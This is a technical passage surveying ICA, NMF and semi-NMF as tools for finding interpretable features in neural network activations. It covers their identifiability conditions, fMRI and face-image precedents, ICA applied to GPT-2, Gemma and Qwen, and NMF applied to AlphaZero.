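*Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* (Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues, 2013), a reply, points out that changing the size of a box also changes the distribution of the source. Medium and large boxes give sources with two peaks and an excess kurtosis near zero, which neither algorithm can handle in its standard setting. The researchers reran the simulation with independent sources, random mixing matrices and a fourth, very large box. They also added ICA-EBM, which adapts to many shapes of distribution. The table gives the average separation error, which ranges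 from 0 to 1. Calhoun and colleagues count anything below 0.1 as good.

| Box | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | Infomax, standard setting | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.039 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.146 | 0.743 | 0.049 |
| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.310 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.015 |

ICA-EBM separated all four pairs, so independence was enough to identify the sources. The other two algorithms failed because of their additional assumptions. They did best with the very large box, where most voxels are active and the sources are the least sparse of the four. Calhoun and colleagues also answered a second argument, that ICA had separated Gaussian sources because they were sparse. The sources in that example were mixtures of Gaussians with different variances and had excess kurtosis above 3, so they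 were not Gaussian.

The reply is convincing about what ICA can identify, but less so about sparsity. With a very large box, the background becomes the rare event, so the source usually stays near one nonzero value and occasionally departs from it. Similarly, a feature present in 90% of tokens has the same kurtosis as one present in 10%. Calhoun and colleagues note that a measure of sparsity depends on which value counts as zero. Standard FastICA most easily finds coefficients with rare, large departures from their usual value, and many people would call those sparse.

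Xie, Douglas and colleagues later tested how useful different factorisations are for prediction in *Decoding the Encoding of Functional Brain Networks*. They factorised 304 scans from 51 people and used the results to predict whether a person was watching a video, listening to a cue or resting. A sparse coding method with an L1 penalty (on the sum of absolute values) was more accurate than four variants of ICA, including ICA-EBM, and NMF was the least accurate. This favours sparsity as an assumption about brain maps, but it doesn't show what ICA itself optimises.

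For neural networks, the dispute means that interpretable ICA components are not evidence that a network's features are independent. FastICA returns the most non-Gaussian rotation it can find, even if no rotation gives independent coefficients.

### Features that co-occur, exclude each other or outnumber the dimensions

We can work out how much dependence matters from the whitening step. In whitened data, each feature (scaled to variance one) is the projection onto a unit vector, its reading direction. The correlation ρ between two features is the dot product of their reading directions, so the angle between those directions has cosine ρ. FastICA always returns perpendicular directions, so it cannot match both unless ρ is zero. The perpendicular pair that best fits both is off from each by half the difference between their angle and 90 degrees.

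Features that never occur together are close to independent if they are rare. Daubechies and colleagues make this point for brain maps that are sparse and well separated. If two such features were each present in 1% of tokens, independence would put them together in only one token in 10,000, so the data depart from it only slightly. The correlation is −0.01, and FastICA could come within 0.3 degrees of both reading directions. If each feature is present in 30% of tokens, the correlation is −0.43 and the error grows to 13 degrees. Exclusion is therefore a problem for ICA when the features are broad topics or languages, as it was for PCA.

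When one feature occurs only with another, the two can be strongly correlated however rare they are. Suppose legal language appears in 1% of tokens and contract law in half of those. Their correlation is about 0.71, and it would be almost the same if both were a hundred times rarer. The reading directions are 45 degrees apart, so FastICA must either be off by at least 22 degrees on both or recover one exactly and be off by 45 degrees on the other. Such nesting is common in language, so it is a more serious objection to ICA than exclusion is.

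Under superposition, even the components that ICA does return can mix features. A reading direction in d dimensions can be perpendicular to at most d − 1 linearly independent writing directions, so some interference is unavoidable when there are more than d features. In the earlier example, three features lay 120 degrees apart in two neurons, and PCA had no preferred direction. If those features are independent and equally frequent, the excess kurtosis is also the same in every direction, because the fourth powers of the three cosines always add up to 9/8. A search based on kurtosis therefore has no preferred direction either. Whichever direction it returns, the coefficient responds to at least two of the three features.

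The effect may be milder in a large network. If the surplus features are rare, most of them are absent from any given token, so a coefficient can track one feature fairly well despite occasional interference. How well this works in practice has to be tested.

### Fitting ICA to language models

Researchers first tried ICA on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model assigns to words regardless of context, as in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023). Musil and Mareček (2024) checked whether the components were interpretable with an automated version of the word intruder test, in which a judge has to pick out the unrelated word mixed in with a component's top words. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) count both among the method's successes and ask why it has been used so little on the activations of modern language models.

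Liu and Han think software partly explains why the 2023 SAE paper by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues found ICA weaker than SAEs. That paper used an ordinary FastICA program, which often fails to converge on transformer activations. A few tokens have enormous vectors, and some components turn slowly or oscillate without settling. Liu and Han built a version that runs on GPUs and tested it on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For every layer, they recorded one million residual-stream vectors at random positions in 10,000 documents. They also factorised each model's token embedding table.

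They changed the standard procedure in three ways. First, they divided every activation vector by its length before centring. Second, they relaxed the rule for accepting a fit. The strict rule requires every component's direction to have stopped changing, to within a tolerance of 0.0001. If a layer failed this rule, they still accepted the layer if at least 95% of its components met the tolerance, and flagged the rest as unstable. Third, if a layer failed both rules, they halved the number of components and tried again, down to a minimum of 16.

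On raw activations, 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed the strict rule and 6 passed the looser one. With normalisation, 8 passed the strict rule and 10 passed the looser one. The normalised fit under the looser rule also took about a fifth fewer iterations in total than the raw fit under the strict rule. These fits used a million vectors per layer. With 100,000, normalisation made no difference to the number of layers that passed the strict rule, which was 7 either way.

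Convergence is also weak evidence that the components are real. With only 1,000 normalised vectors, 9 layers passed the strict rule, compared with 8 with a million. Because 1,000 is not much more than GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, whitening puts each token almost in its own direction, and FastICA can converge on components that single out individual tokens. A component that has converged on one sample may not reappear in another.

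Normalisation changes the model as well as the speed of the fit. If activations are sums of independent features, dividing by length makes each feature's coefficient depend on the other features. In the two-neuron example, the French coefficient stays at 1 for a French statement but falls to 0.45 for a French question, because the question feature lengthens the vector. The effect is probably smaller in a large network, where many features contribute to the length of every vector. Even so, the coefficients describe only the directions of activation vectors, not their sizes.

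ICA is attractive because it needs few resources. Liu and Han contrast their million vectors per layer with Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs, which used between 4 and 16 billion training tokens for each SAE and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. The drawback is that ICA's dictionary is small, and even smaller in the layers that were hard to fit.

### Kurtosis and context

To check that the fit had worked, Liu and Han compared the excess kurtosis of the ICA coefficients with that of projections on 32,768 random directions per layer and on the decoder directions of public SAEs. In every model, the random projections were close to Gaussian, the projections on SAE directions were clearly less Gaussian, and the ICA coefficients were the least Gaussian.

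ICA unsurprisingly beats random directions, since FastICA maximises non-Gaussianity. The comparison with SAEs favours ICA, because it uses ICA's reading directions but the SAEs' decoder directions, which are writing directions. Projecting onto decoder directions picks up interference from other features, which makes the result more Gaussian. The SAEs' own encoder activations might well have had heavier tails.

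In a more informative experiment, Liu and Han measured how much text a component needs. They took the examples with the highest scores for each component (about 20 on average) and fed the model only the last token, then the last two, and so on up to eleven. They recorded the shortest text for which the component was again among the 15 strongest at the last token, with the same sign. They call the average of these lengths over the examples the effective receptive field. In early layers, most components needed only the token itself. Later layers had more components that depended on context, and the components that needed the most context were often most common in the middle layers.

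Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with a rank correlation between −0.41 and −0.50 depending on the model. A GPT-2 component for the word "after" had an excess kurtosis of 298 and needed one token. Another, for the repetition of an earlier section header, had a kurtosis of 23 and needed 7.7 tokens on average. Liu and Han suggest that this explains why earlier work found better automated explanations for SAE features with high kurtosis. A component that responds to a single word shows its trigger in every top example, so it is easy to label. They describe this only as a correlation. Anyone who sorts ICA components by kurtosis and reads from the top will see mostly word detectors, and may wrongly conclude that ICA finds nothing else.

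### The label audit and its missing control

Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each model and had expert annotators label them. An annotator looked at the top examples, proposed a label, and wrote prompts that should activate the component and similar ones that should not. Because ICA coefficients can be positive or negative, and the two sides can mean different things, the annotators labelled only the side with the strongest example.

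They labeled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence, 8 with medium and 7 with low, and could not interpret the remaining 8. The number of high-confidence labels was similar in all three models (44, 43 and 40 out of 50). The largest group, 54 components, responded mainly to particular words, and 33 responded to short phrases. Others responded to something broader, such as a GPT-2 component labeled "gaming language", which scored 21.5 on a sentence about fighting a dragon before a teammate was ready and 0.16 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner.

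A second expert then wrote new prompts for each of the 127 confident labels and judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported, rejecting none. This expert had seen the original labels, and two people choosing labels separately might have agreed less often.

The audit did not include principal components or random directions as controls. The study uses random directions only in the kurtosis comparison and PCA only in the probing test below. Annotators could confidently label 85% of ICA components, but we don't know how many they could have labelled in another basis of the same size. The prompt tests strengthen the study by making careless labels less likely to pass. But some principal components may also pass such tests, and without a control, the 85% figure cannot show that independence is a better constraint than variance.

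Liu and Han also studied how components combine within a single token, using a paragraph that contains the word "bank" four times, twice for a financial institution and twice for a riverside. In GPT-2's embeddings, all four have identical coefficients because they are the same token. By the middle layers, the first riverside "bank" had strong coefficients on components with labels such as "water" and "place", while the first financial one had "financial" and "organization". No single component separated the two senses. The second riverside "bank" looked financial, which was correct because the words that reveal its meaning come later in the sentence, and GPT-2's representation of a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A label can therefore look wrong to an annotator who has read the later text.

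### Probing, and what splitting the signs changes

The comparison with PCA and SAEs used SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs. Its sparse probing test averages each feature's activation over a text, picks the few features that best separate one class of texts from the others (world news from other news, for example), and trains a linear classifier on only those features. High accuracy suggests that the representation concentrates the concept in a few features. Over eight data sets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. It also beat ITDA, a dictionary method that needs little training. On the one Gemma layer where the comparison was possible, ICA beat SAEs with smaller dictionaries, which suggests that a compact dictionary alone doesn't explain its performance.

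SAE activations are never negative, whereas ICA and PCA coefficients can be. To fit the benchmark, Liu and Han split each signed coefficient s into two non-negative halves,

max(s, 0) and max(−s, 0),

and let the classifier choose between them separately. This seems like a formality, but it changes what the test measures. Write C⁺ for the positive parts of the coefficients and C⁻ for the sizes of the negative parts. Then

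CD = C⁺D + C⁻(−D),

which is a factorisation with 2k components in opposite pairs and non-negative coefficients. In other words, it has the form of semi-NMF. The two halves of a coefficient are also strongly dependent, since one must be zero whenever the other is positive. The independence that defines ICA no longer holds for the features under test.

Because the program averages over tokens after the split, the classifier can use information that a signed average would lose. Suppose a component scores 4 on one token of a two-token text and −4 on the other. The signed average is zero, the same as if the component were zero on both tokens, but each half averages 2. The result therefore supports using ICA directions to build one-sided detectors, but doesn't show how well the signed coefficients would do. The program treats PCA components the same way, so comparing them with ICA is still fair,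 and this comparison is the paper's best evidence that non-Gaussianity is a better criterion than variance for choosing directions.

ICA centres the data, so a coefficient of zero means the feature is at its average, not that it is absent. For an on-off feature present in 10% of tokens, the coefficient is 3 when the feature is present and −0.33 when it is absent. The negative half therefore weakly detects the feature's absence and is active in 90% of tokens. This matters less for rarer features. For a feature present in 1% of tokens, the two values are 9.95 and −0.10.

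The same halves went into a second test, targeted probe perturbation. The program trains a classifier for every class, sets the features most associated with one class to zero, and reconstructs the activations. If the features are good, this should damage the classifier for the target class and leave the others alone. ICA did better than the public SAEs when a small or medium number of features were removed. With larger numbers, the SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook it. Liu and Han attribute this to ICA's small dictionary, since removing the same number of features takes out a much larger share of it and makes damage to other classes harder to avoid. The test did not include PCA, and they warn against relying on the test's scores alone because they can depend on the benchmark's settings.

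Barez and colleagues conclude from these results that it is unclear whether ICA is just a simple baseline or a method that poor implementations have held back.

### How far ICA and SAEs agree

If two methods with different assumptions find the same direction, that direction is less likely to be an artifact of either method. Liu and Han therefore matched each ICA component to the SAE decoder direction with the largest absolute cosine similarity. This time they used ICA's writing directions, which are the appropriate ones to compare with a decoder. Most components overlapped moderately with their nearest SAE direction, across layers and models. A few matched closely, and a few had almost no overlap.

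They picked the components with the lowest, middle and highest overlap in each model's audit sample. The lowest cosines were between 0.08 and 0.10, the middle ones between 0.42 and 0.44, and the highest between 0.68 and 0.75. The best match among 30,000 random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15, so 0.44 is far above chance, though it still corresponds to an angle of 64 degrees. The nearest SAE feature was active on the ICA component's top example in all the middle and high cases and in none of the low ones.

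A component without an SAE counterpart could be a feature that the SAE missed, a blend of several SAE features, or an artefact of ICA, and the cosine alone doesn't show which. The low-overlap GPT-2 component was confidently labelled "water, removed". The second auditor supported this label but narrowed it to the word "water".

ICA and SAE activations also spread differently over a sentence. In a sentence about depositing a cheque, the strongest SAE features mostly peaked at one token or a short span, while several ICA components stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". Liu and Han take this as a sign that ICA picks up broader context. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that ICA has no sparsity penalty to drive small coefficients to exactly zero, so some of the spread may be interference from other features.

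## NMF: non-negative components and coefficients

NMF requires that neither C nor D has a negative entry. It makes no assumption about how often features occur together. Lee and Seung contrasted NMF with ICA on this point in 1999, in the article on faces that made NMF popular. They argued that the parts of a face tend to appear together, so a method that looks for independent coefficients is badly suited to finding them.

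### The objective and the multiplicative updates

NMF minimises ‖X − CD‖², the sum of the squared differences between the entries of X and CD, subject to C ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0. It doesn't centre X, because subtracting the column means would create negative entries. Lee and Seung (2001), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, gave two rules that a program applies in turn until the error stops falling:

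D ← D × (CᵀX) / (CᵀCD)

C ← C × (XDᵀ) / (CDDᵀ)

The products inside the brackets are matrix products, while the multiplication and division outside them are entry by entry. In each rule, the denominator is the numerator with X replaced by the reconstruction CD. If the reconstruction of a neuron is too small on the tokens where a component is active, the ratio is above 1 and the component's entry for that neuron grows. The entry shrinks if the reconstruction is too large, and every ratio is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect.

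Lee and Seung's update rules keep the entries non-negative because they only multiply and divide non-negative numbers. Ordinary gradient descent subtracts, so it can make an entry negative. Lee and Seung showed that their rules are a form of gradient descent with a separate step size for each entry, and proved that the updates never increase the error.

Unlike PCA, NMF isn't guaranteed to find the best solution. The error is convex in C when D is fixed and in D when C is fixed, but not in both together, so the program may stop at a solution that is only locally the best. *Deep Matrix Factorizations* (De Handschutter, Gillis and Siebert, 2020) notes that finding the global optimum is NP-hard. Most programs therefore improve C and D alternately.

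### The argument for parts

Lee and Seung's case for NMF rests on the absence of cancellation. Suppose the fit is exact and component j has coefficient C_ij on token i. The other components can only add to the reconstruction, so for every neuron m

C_ij D_jm ≤ X_im.

When an NMF component appears in an activation vector, its value at each neuron, scaled by its coefficient, cannot exceed that neuron's activation. If a neuron is inactive on a token, no component active on that token can include the neuron. PCA has no such restriction because one component can subtract activity that another adds, so a principal component, unlike an NMF component, need not resemble anything in the data.

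Lee and Seung found facial parts by factorising 2,429 photographs of faces into 49 components. Fu and colleagues ran the same algorithm on 13,232 larger photographs and again found facial parts among 49 components.

But the inequality only limits how large a component can be. A whole face fits inside a photograph of that face, so non-negativity does not by itself exclude components that represent whole objects. Lee and Seung did not claim that non-negativity was sufficient for finding parts, and they did not expect the method to find the parts of objects photographed from very different angles.

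### When the answer is unique

The non-negative combinations of k components form a cone, which generalizes the wedge in the two-neuron example. The cone must contain every row of X because the coefficients are non-negative. It must also lie inside the region where no neuron is negative, because the components are non-negative. Any cone with k edges that meets both requirements gives an exact solution.

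*When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden, 2003) uses this picture to examine when only one such cone exists. Suppose there are as many components as neurons and every activation is strictly positive. The neuron axes form one valid cone. Tilting each axis slightly towards the centre of this cone gives a narrower cone that still contains the data, so there are infinitely many solutions.

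In general, uniqueness requires zeros in both C and D, and a short calculation shows where they must be. Write c_p for column p of C and d_p for row p of D. Suppose that component q is active only on tokens where component p is active too. Then for any small enough ε > 0,

c_p d_p + c_q d_q = (c_p − εc_q) d_p + c_q (d_q + εd_p).

The right-hand side is another valid factorisation. Its coefficients are still non-negative because p is active wherever q is, but component q now includes some of p. The same argument with C and D swapped shows that if p uses every neuron that q uses, we can subtract a little of q from p.

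NMF can therefore have a unique answer only if, for every two features q and p, some input activates q without p and some neuron responds to q but not to p. In the two-neuron example, no neuron responded to French alone, so the question component was not uniquely determined. Contract law occurs only within legal language, so no input activates the contract law feature without the legal language feature. NMF therefore fails on nested features, as ICA does, even though it doesn't need features to be independent.

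These requirements are necessary but not sufficient. The simplest sufficient condition is separability, a term that researchers apply to both factors:

- D is separable if each feature has a neuron that responds to it alone. This is close to Donoho and Stodden's usage, in which each part of an image has a pixel that is on only when the part is present.
- C is separable if, for each feature, some input activates that feature and no other. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces this version to satellite imaging, where it means that each material on the ground fills at least one pixel by itself.

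If both factors are separable, the exact factorisation is unique. Separability of C alone is enough to make the components rows of X, up to scale. Fu and colleagues describe algorithms that search for these rows directly, using the fact that no mixture of other rows can reproduce them.

Neither version of separability seems plausible for a language model. Its activations on a token may reflect the word, its part of speech, the language and the topic at once, so it is hard to imagine an input that activates only one feature. Under superposition, features do not have separate neurons, and if they did, a researcher could read them without a factorisation. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) describes separability of both factors as too strong an assumption for most data sets in any field.

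A weaker condition often suffices. As *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) recounts, Huang and colleagues replaced separability with a requirement that the rows of C be "sufficiently scattered". Treat each row as a point in k-dimensional space. The cone that these points span must contain the round cone of all vectors c with

c₁ + … + c_k ≥ √(k − 1) ‖c‖,

which touches every face of the non-negative region, a face being the set of points where one particular coefficient is zero. A further technical condition excludes borderline cases. With three features, it is enough that each pair occurs without the third, sometimes with more than twice as much of one and sometimes with more than twice as much of the other. No input has to activate a feature alone.

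*Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* gives a theorem that the exact factorisation is unique if C and D are both sufficiently scattered and k equals the rank of X. The scattering condition on D applies to its columns, which list how strongly each feature drives a given neuron.

In practice, D is more likely than C to fail this condition. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) explains that coefficients are usually sparse enough to satisfy it, whereas components often are not. More data can help with C, since *Recovering Joint Probability of Discrete Random Variables from Pairwise Marginals* (2020) notes that a taller random matrix is more likely to be sufficiently scattered. But the number of neurons is fixed, and if a network spreads each feature over many of them, recording more tokens won't make D sparser.

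### A test with stick figures

Donoho and Stodden tested NMF on images whose parts they knew. Their Swimmer data set has 256 pictures of a stick figure with a torso and four limbs, one picture for each combination of the four positions each limb can take. A limb can be in only one position at a time, so the 16 limb positions are not independent and the ICA model does not hold.

With 16 components, Lee and Seung's program recovered all 16 limb positions, but several also contained a faint copy of the torso. The torso is in every picture, so every limb occurs only together with it. Since each picture has exactly four limbs, we can write

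torso + four limbs = the sum over the four limbs of (limb + torso/4),

and other ways of dividing the torso work equally well. A feature that is always present in a network would spread into the other components in the same way. PCA avoids this by subtracting the mean, which NMF cannot do.

Donoho and Stodden give a theorem that NMF must recover the parts in data sets that are like this one but have no torso. The theorem fails for the smallest such data set, which has two parts with two positions each. That data set contains only four pictures, so NMF with four components can return the whole pictures instead of the parts.

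### Penalties that select the narrowest cone

When many cones fit the data, adding a penalty can narrow the choice. De Handschutter and colleagues describe two common penalties. Minimum-volume NMF penalises the volume that the components span, which is the square root of the determinant of DDᵀ. For components of length one, this volume is 1 if they are perpendicular and approaches 0 as their directions converge. Sparse NMF allows only a limited number of nonzero entries.

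Minimum-volume NMF can recover the true components from exact data if C is sufficiently scattered and the method fixes the scale suitably, even if D is not sufficiently scattered. The volume penalty is still an assumption about the network, because preferring the narrowest cone fails when one feature occurs only with another, as in the two-neuron example.

Fu and colleagues compared topic models on 1,683 news articles to show how much identifiability can matter. An algorithm with an identifiability guarantee returned five clean topics, including a strike at General Motors and the 1997 NBA final. Latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard method without a known guarantee, spread the words of one political scandal over several topics. The methods differ in other ways, so the guarantee may not explain all of the difference in their results.

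### When NMF returns wholes

NMF doesn't always find parts, even in photographs of faces. *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints* (Hoyer, 2004) reproduced Lee and Seung's result on their own collection, CBCL. On another collection, ORL, the components were whole faces, as Li and colleagues had reported in 2001. They thought the main reason was that the ORL faces were less well aligned. If a nose falls on different pixels in different photographs, no single component can represent it.

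Hoyer then let the user set how sparse the components or the coefficients should be. His measure for a vector v of length d is

(√d − ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂) / (√d − 1),

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖v‖₂ the ordinary length. It is 1 if only one entry is nonzero and 0 if all entries have the same size. He also factorised small patches of natural images, after splitting the contrast at each pixel into a positive and a negative channel.

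| Data | Constraint | Components |
|---|---|---|
| CBCL faces | None | Parts |
| CBCL faces | Component sparseness 0.8 | Parts |
| CBCL faces | Component sparseness 0.2 | Wholes |
| CBCL faces | Coefficient sparseness 0.8 | Wholes |
| ORL faces | None | Wholes |
| ORL faces | Component sparseness 0.75 | Parts |
| Natural image patches | None | Round blobs |
| Natural image patches | Coefficient sparseness 0.85 | Oriented edges |

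NMF finds parts or wholes in the same CBCL photographs depending on the setting. Finding parts is therefore weak evidence that a network represents its inputs as parts, unless the result holds across settings. Hoyer thinks there is no general answer to whether components or coefficients should be sparse. In his example, a doctor expects most diseases to be rare but each to cause many symptoms, which calls for sparse coefficients and unconstrained components. Superposition describes networks similarly, with rare features that each involve many neurons.

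### The number of components and the starting point

The number of components, k, affects NMF more than PCA because NMF solutions aren't nested. Increasing k by one can change every component. When k equals the number of neurons, d, using each neuron as a component always reconstructs the activations perfectly but is uninformative.

If k is too small, NMF can miss features. In the example from the PCA section, the network has one neuron each for law, medicine and sport, and each text has one topic. With k = 3, NMF returns exactly the three topics, whereas PCA returned contrasts. With k = 2, the best solution keeps law and medicine and reconstructs every sport text as zero, because sport is the rarest topic and omitting it adds less squared error than omitting either of the others. NMF therefore shares PCA's bias against rare and weak features.

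The starting values matter as well, even if the best factorisation is unique, because the program may stop at a local optimum. *FACE* (2025), a variant for image classifiers, starts from a non-negative version of the singular value decomposition (NNDSVD) to make the fit faster and more stable. A fixed starting point makes runs repeatable, but they may all reach the same poor solution. NNDSVD also sets many entries to zero, and Lee and Seung's multiplicative updates can never make a zero entry positive. *FACE* instead uses gradient steps, which can make zero entries positive.

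### Image classifiers

NMF suited the image classifiers of the 2010s because many of them used the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In 2018, Chris Olah and colleagues used NMF to sort a classifier's activations into a few groups of neurons. The 2019 thesis *Evaluating and Interpreting Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Non-negative Matrix Factorization* turned the coefficients into heatmaps showing where in an image each component was active. The heatmaps highlighted parts of objects, and some parts divided further into sub-parts.

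The thesis also tested the heatmaps quantitatively by using them to outline the objects that a set of images had in common. The results matched or beat those of specialised methods of the time, although the classifier had been trained only on labels for whole images. The components therefore carried information about where objects were, but the test doesn't show that another factorisation of the same layer would have done worse.

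CRAFT, from 2023, applies NMF to one class at a time, such as parachutes. According to the thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), it takes random crops from images of the class and records an intermediate layer's activations for each crop. In a convolutional network, it averages the activations over all positions in the crop before factorising them. One reason the thesis gives for preferring NMF is that its constraints encourage sparsity in both factors. But averaging works against this sparsity and removes some of the zeros that uniqueness depends on, because a neuron's average is zero only if the neuron is inactive at every position.

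*Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (Roberts et al., 2025) explains that methods like CRAFT, in addition to factorising, vary the coefficients and measure how much of the resulting variance in the network's output involves each component, alone or in combination with others. This tests whether the classifier is sensitive to a component, which reconstruction error cannot do, but not whether the component is the only reasonable choice.

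### AlphaZero

The best-known use of NMF outside image recognition is on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained probes, small models that predict known chess concepts from the network's activations. Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to test, so the team then used NMF to look for others.

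AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers. After each block, it has 256 non-negative activations for each of the 64 squares on the board. McGrath and colleagues took 10,000 random positions and treated every square as a separate row, so X had 640,000 rows and 256 columns. They used 36 components per block, or 720 in total. To interpret a component, they took a position and drew the component's 64 coefficients on the board, one per square. This assumes that the activations for a square describe that square and its surroundings, which the architecture encourages but doesn't guarantee.

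Some components matched recognisable calculations. One series of components appeared to show where the player's pieces could move diagonally, and another did the same for the opponent. In the first block, these components covered moves of at most three squares, and longer moves appeared in later blocks. This fits the architecture, in which each convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares. In the third block, one component seemed to represent how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Another appeared to mark good moves for the current player, such as capturing an undefended queen.

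McGrath and colleagues called their investigation preliminary and presented selected examples. Most components in later blocks remained unexplained. They suggested that 36 might be the wrong number of components, that the activations might not line up with the squares, or that some components might be too complex to understand without reference to earlier blocks. Their interpretations held in most of the 50 random positions they published, but they wrote that an interpretation is definitive only after quantitative validation, ideally by changing the input.

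The growing range of the diagonal moves is the strongest evidence, because NMF was given no information about the rules of chess or the layout of the board. It shows that the layers contain this information in a form that a non-negative component can capture. We don't know how many of the 720 components are equally clear, or whether individual neurons would have been just as clear.

### Later work

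Later research on image classifiers has examined how people and networks use the components. Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, modified ICE, which factorises a classifier's activations with NMF and approximates its predictions with a linear model. They replaced the linear model with a decision tree, and participants in their study found the resulting explanations easier to understand. Roberts et al. used NMF components to explain a model's uncertainty rather than its predicted class.

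In both NMF and PCA, squared error does not measure how reconstruction affects later layers, so *FACE* also requires the reconstructed activations to produce predictions close to the original ones. This links the components to what the network uses, but makes them depend on the chosen output as well as on the activations.

For language models, researchers have largely moved to semi-NMF. Barez and colleagues call classical NMF unsuitable for neural networks because activations can be negative, and warn that removing the negative values in preprocessing may distort the data. This objection applies to most current language models, but not to AlphaZero or to image classifiers with ReLU. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) gives the same reason for using semi-NMF on MLP activations.

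## Semi-NMF: non-negative coefficients, components of either sign

Like NMF, semi-NMF requires the coefficients in C to be non-negative, but X and the components in D can have entries of either sign. Non-negative coefficients alone determine very little about the components, so the user's other choices matter more than they do in NMF.

### From k-means to semi-NMF

Ding, Li and Jordan arrived at semi-NMF through k-means clustering in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2008 manuscript, published in 2010). K-means assigns each activation vector to one of k clusters and summarises each cluster by its centroid, the average of its members. We can write the result as X ≈ CD, where the rows of D are the centroids and each row of C has a 1 for the vector's own cluster and zeros elsewhere. The total squared distance between the vectors and their centroids is ‖X − CD‖², the error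 that all four methods minimise.

In the k-means factorisation, the centroids can have negative entries but the coefficients cannot, and each vector belongs to exactly one cluster. Ding and colleagues kept the sign constraints but let each coefficient be any non-negative number, so that a vector can belong to several clusters in different amounts. This gives semi-NMF. They also introduced convex NMF, which further requires every component to be a weighted average of the data vectors.

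Their algorithm alternates between two updates. When C is fixed, nothing restricts D, so the best choice is the ordinary least-squares solution:

D = (CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀX

When D is fixed, the coefficients follow a multiplicative rule:

C ← C × √( [(XDᵀ)⁺ + C(DDᵀ)⁻] / [(XDᵀ)⁻ + C(DDᵀ)⁺] )

Here A⁺ is the matrix A with its negative entries set to zero, and A⁻ contains the absolute values of those negative entries, with zeros elsewhere, so that A = A⁺ − A⁻. The multiplication sign, division and square root apply entry by entry. The terms in the numerator increase the coefficient, and those in the denominator decrease it. If X and D are non-negative, both minus terms are zero and the rule becomes Lee and Seung's NMF update with a square root over the ratio.

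Ding and colleagues proved that neither update increases the error. They start from a k-means clustering and add 0.2 to every coefficient, because a multiplicative rule can't change a zero. Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, point out that the multiplicative rule sometimes divides by zero, can stall at a point that isn't a local optimum, and converges more slowly than an alternative that solves exactly for one component's coefficients at a time.

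### One extra component is enough to fit anything

The non-negativity constraint is weak, because any exact factorisation with k components and coefficients of either sign can become a semi-NMF with k + 1 components. Gillis and Kumar prove this by adding a component equal to minus the sum of the others, with an initial coefficient of zero for every token. All k + 1 components now sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every coefficient of a token doesn't change its reconstruction. Adding the size of the token's most negative coefficient makes all its coefficients non-negative.

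For example, let the components be two neurons, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let a token have the activations (−3, 2). The extra component is (−1, −1). Adding 3 to the coefficients −3, 2 and 0 gives 0, 5 and 3, and indeed

0 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0, 1) + 3 × (−1, −1) = (−3, 2).

The same three components reconstruct every possible pair of activations. In general, the d neurons and one extra component reconstruct any matrix with d columns, even one of random numbers. A perfect fit with d + 1 or more components is therefore not evidence that a network's features are present in non-negative amounts.

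The non-negativity constraint also has little effect on the error when k is small. Gillis and Kumar show that the best semi-NMF with k components has an error no larger than that of the best unconstrained factorisation with k − 1 components. Its error is also no smaller than that of the best unconstrained factorisation with k components. If a user fits 100 components and the hundredth singular direction of X accounts for 0.1% of the sum of squares, requiring non-negative coefficients raises the smallest achievable error by at most 0.1% of that sum.

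Requiring non-negative coefficients often adds no components. Gillis and Kumar prove that an exact semi-NMF needs no more components than an unconstrained factorization if all nonzero activation vectors lie strictly on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. Non-negative activations always meet this condition, because the entries of each nonzero vector have a positive sum. Subtracting the column means breaks the condition, because vectors that average to zero can't all lie strictly on one side, so an exact semi-NMF then needs an extra component.

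Gillis and Kumar question whether plain semi-NMF makes sense for non-negative data, such as ReLU activations. They find that in almost all such cases, a simple transformation of the singular value decomposition gives an optimal solution. In that solution, each component's coefficients usually reach zero on just one token, so the component is active on every other token and can hardly serve as a detector.

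### Why the components are never unique

NMF can have a unique answer if C and D have enough zeros in the right places. Semi-NMF with two or more components never does. Take two components p and q, with coefficients c_p and c_q. For any positive ε,

c_p d_p + c_q d_q = c_p (d_p − εd_q) + (c_q + εc_p) d_q.

The new coefficients c_q + εc_p are still non-negative, and the new component d_p − εd_q is allowed because components can have either sign. Semi-NMF always permits this change, whereas NMF permits it only if p uses every neuron that q uses. In the two-neuron example, the change pushes one edge of the wedge outwards, and the wedge can keep widening under the constraint until it reaches a half-turn.

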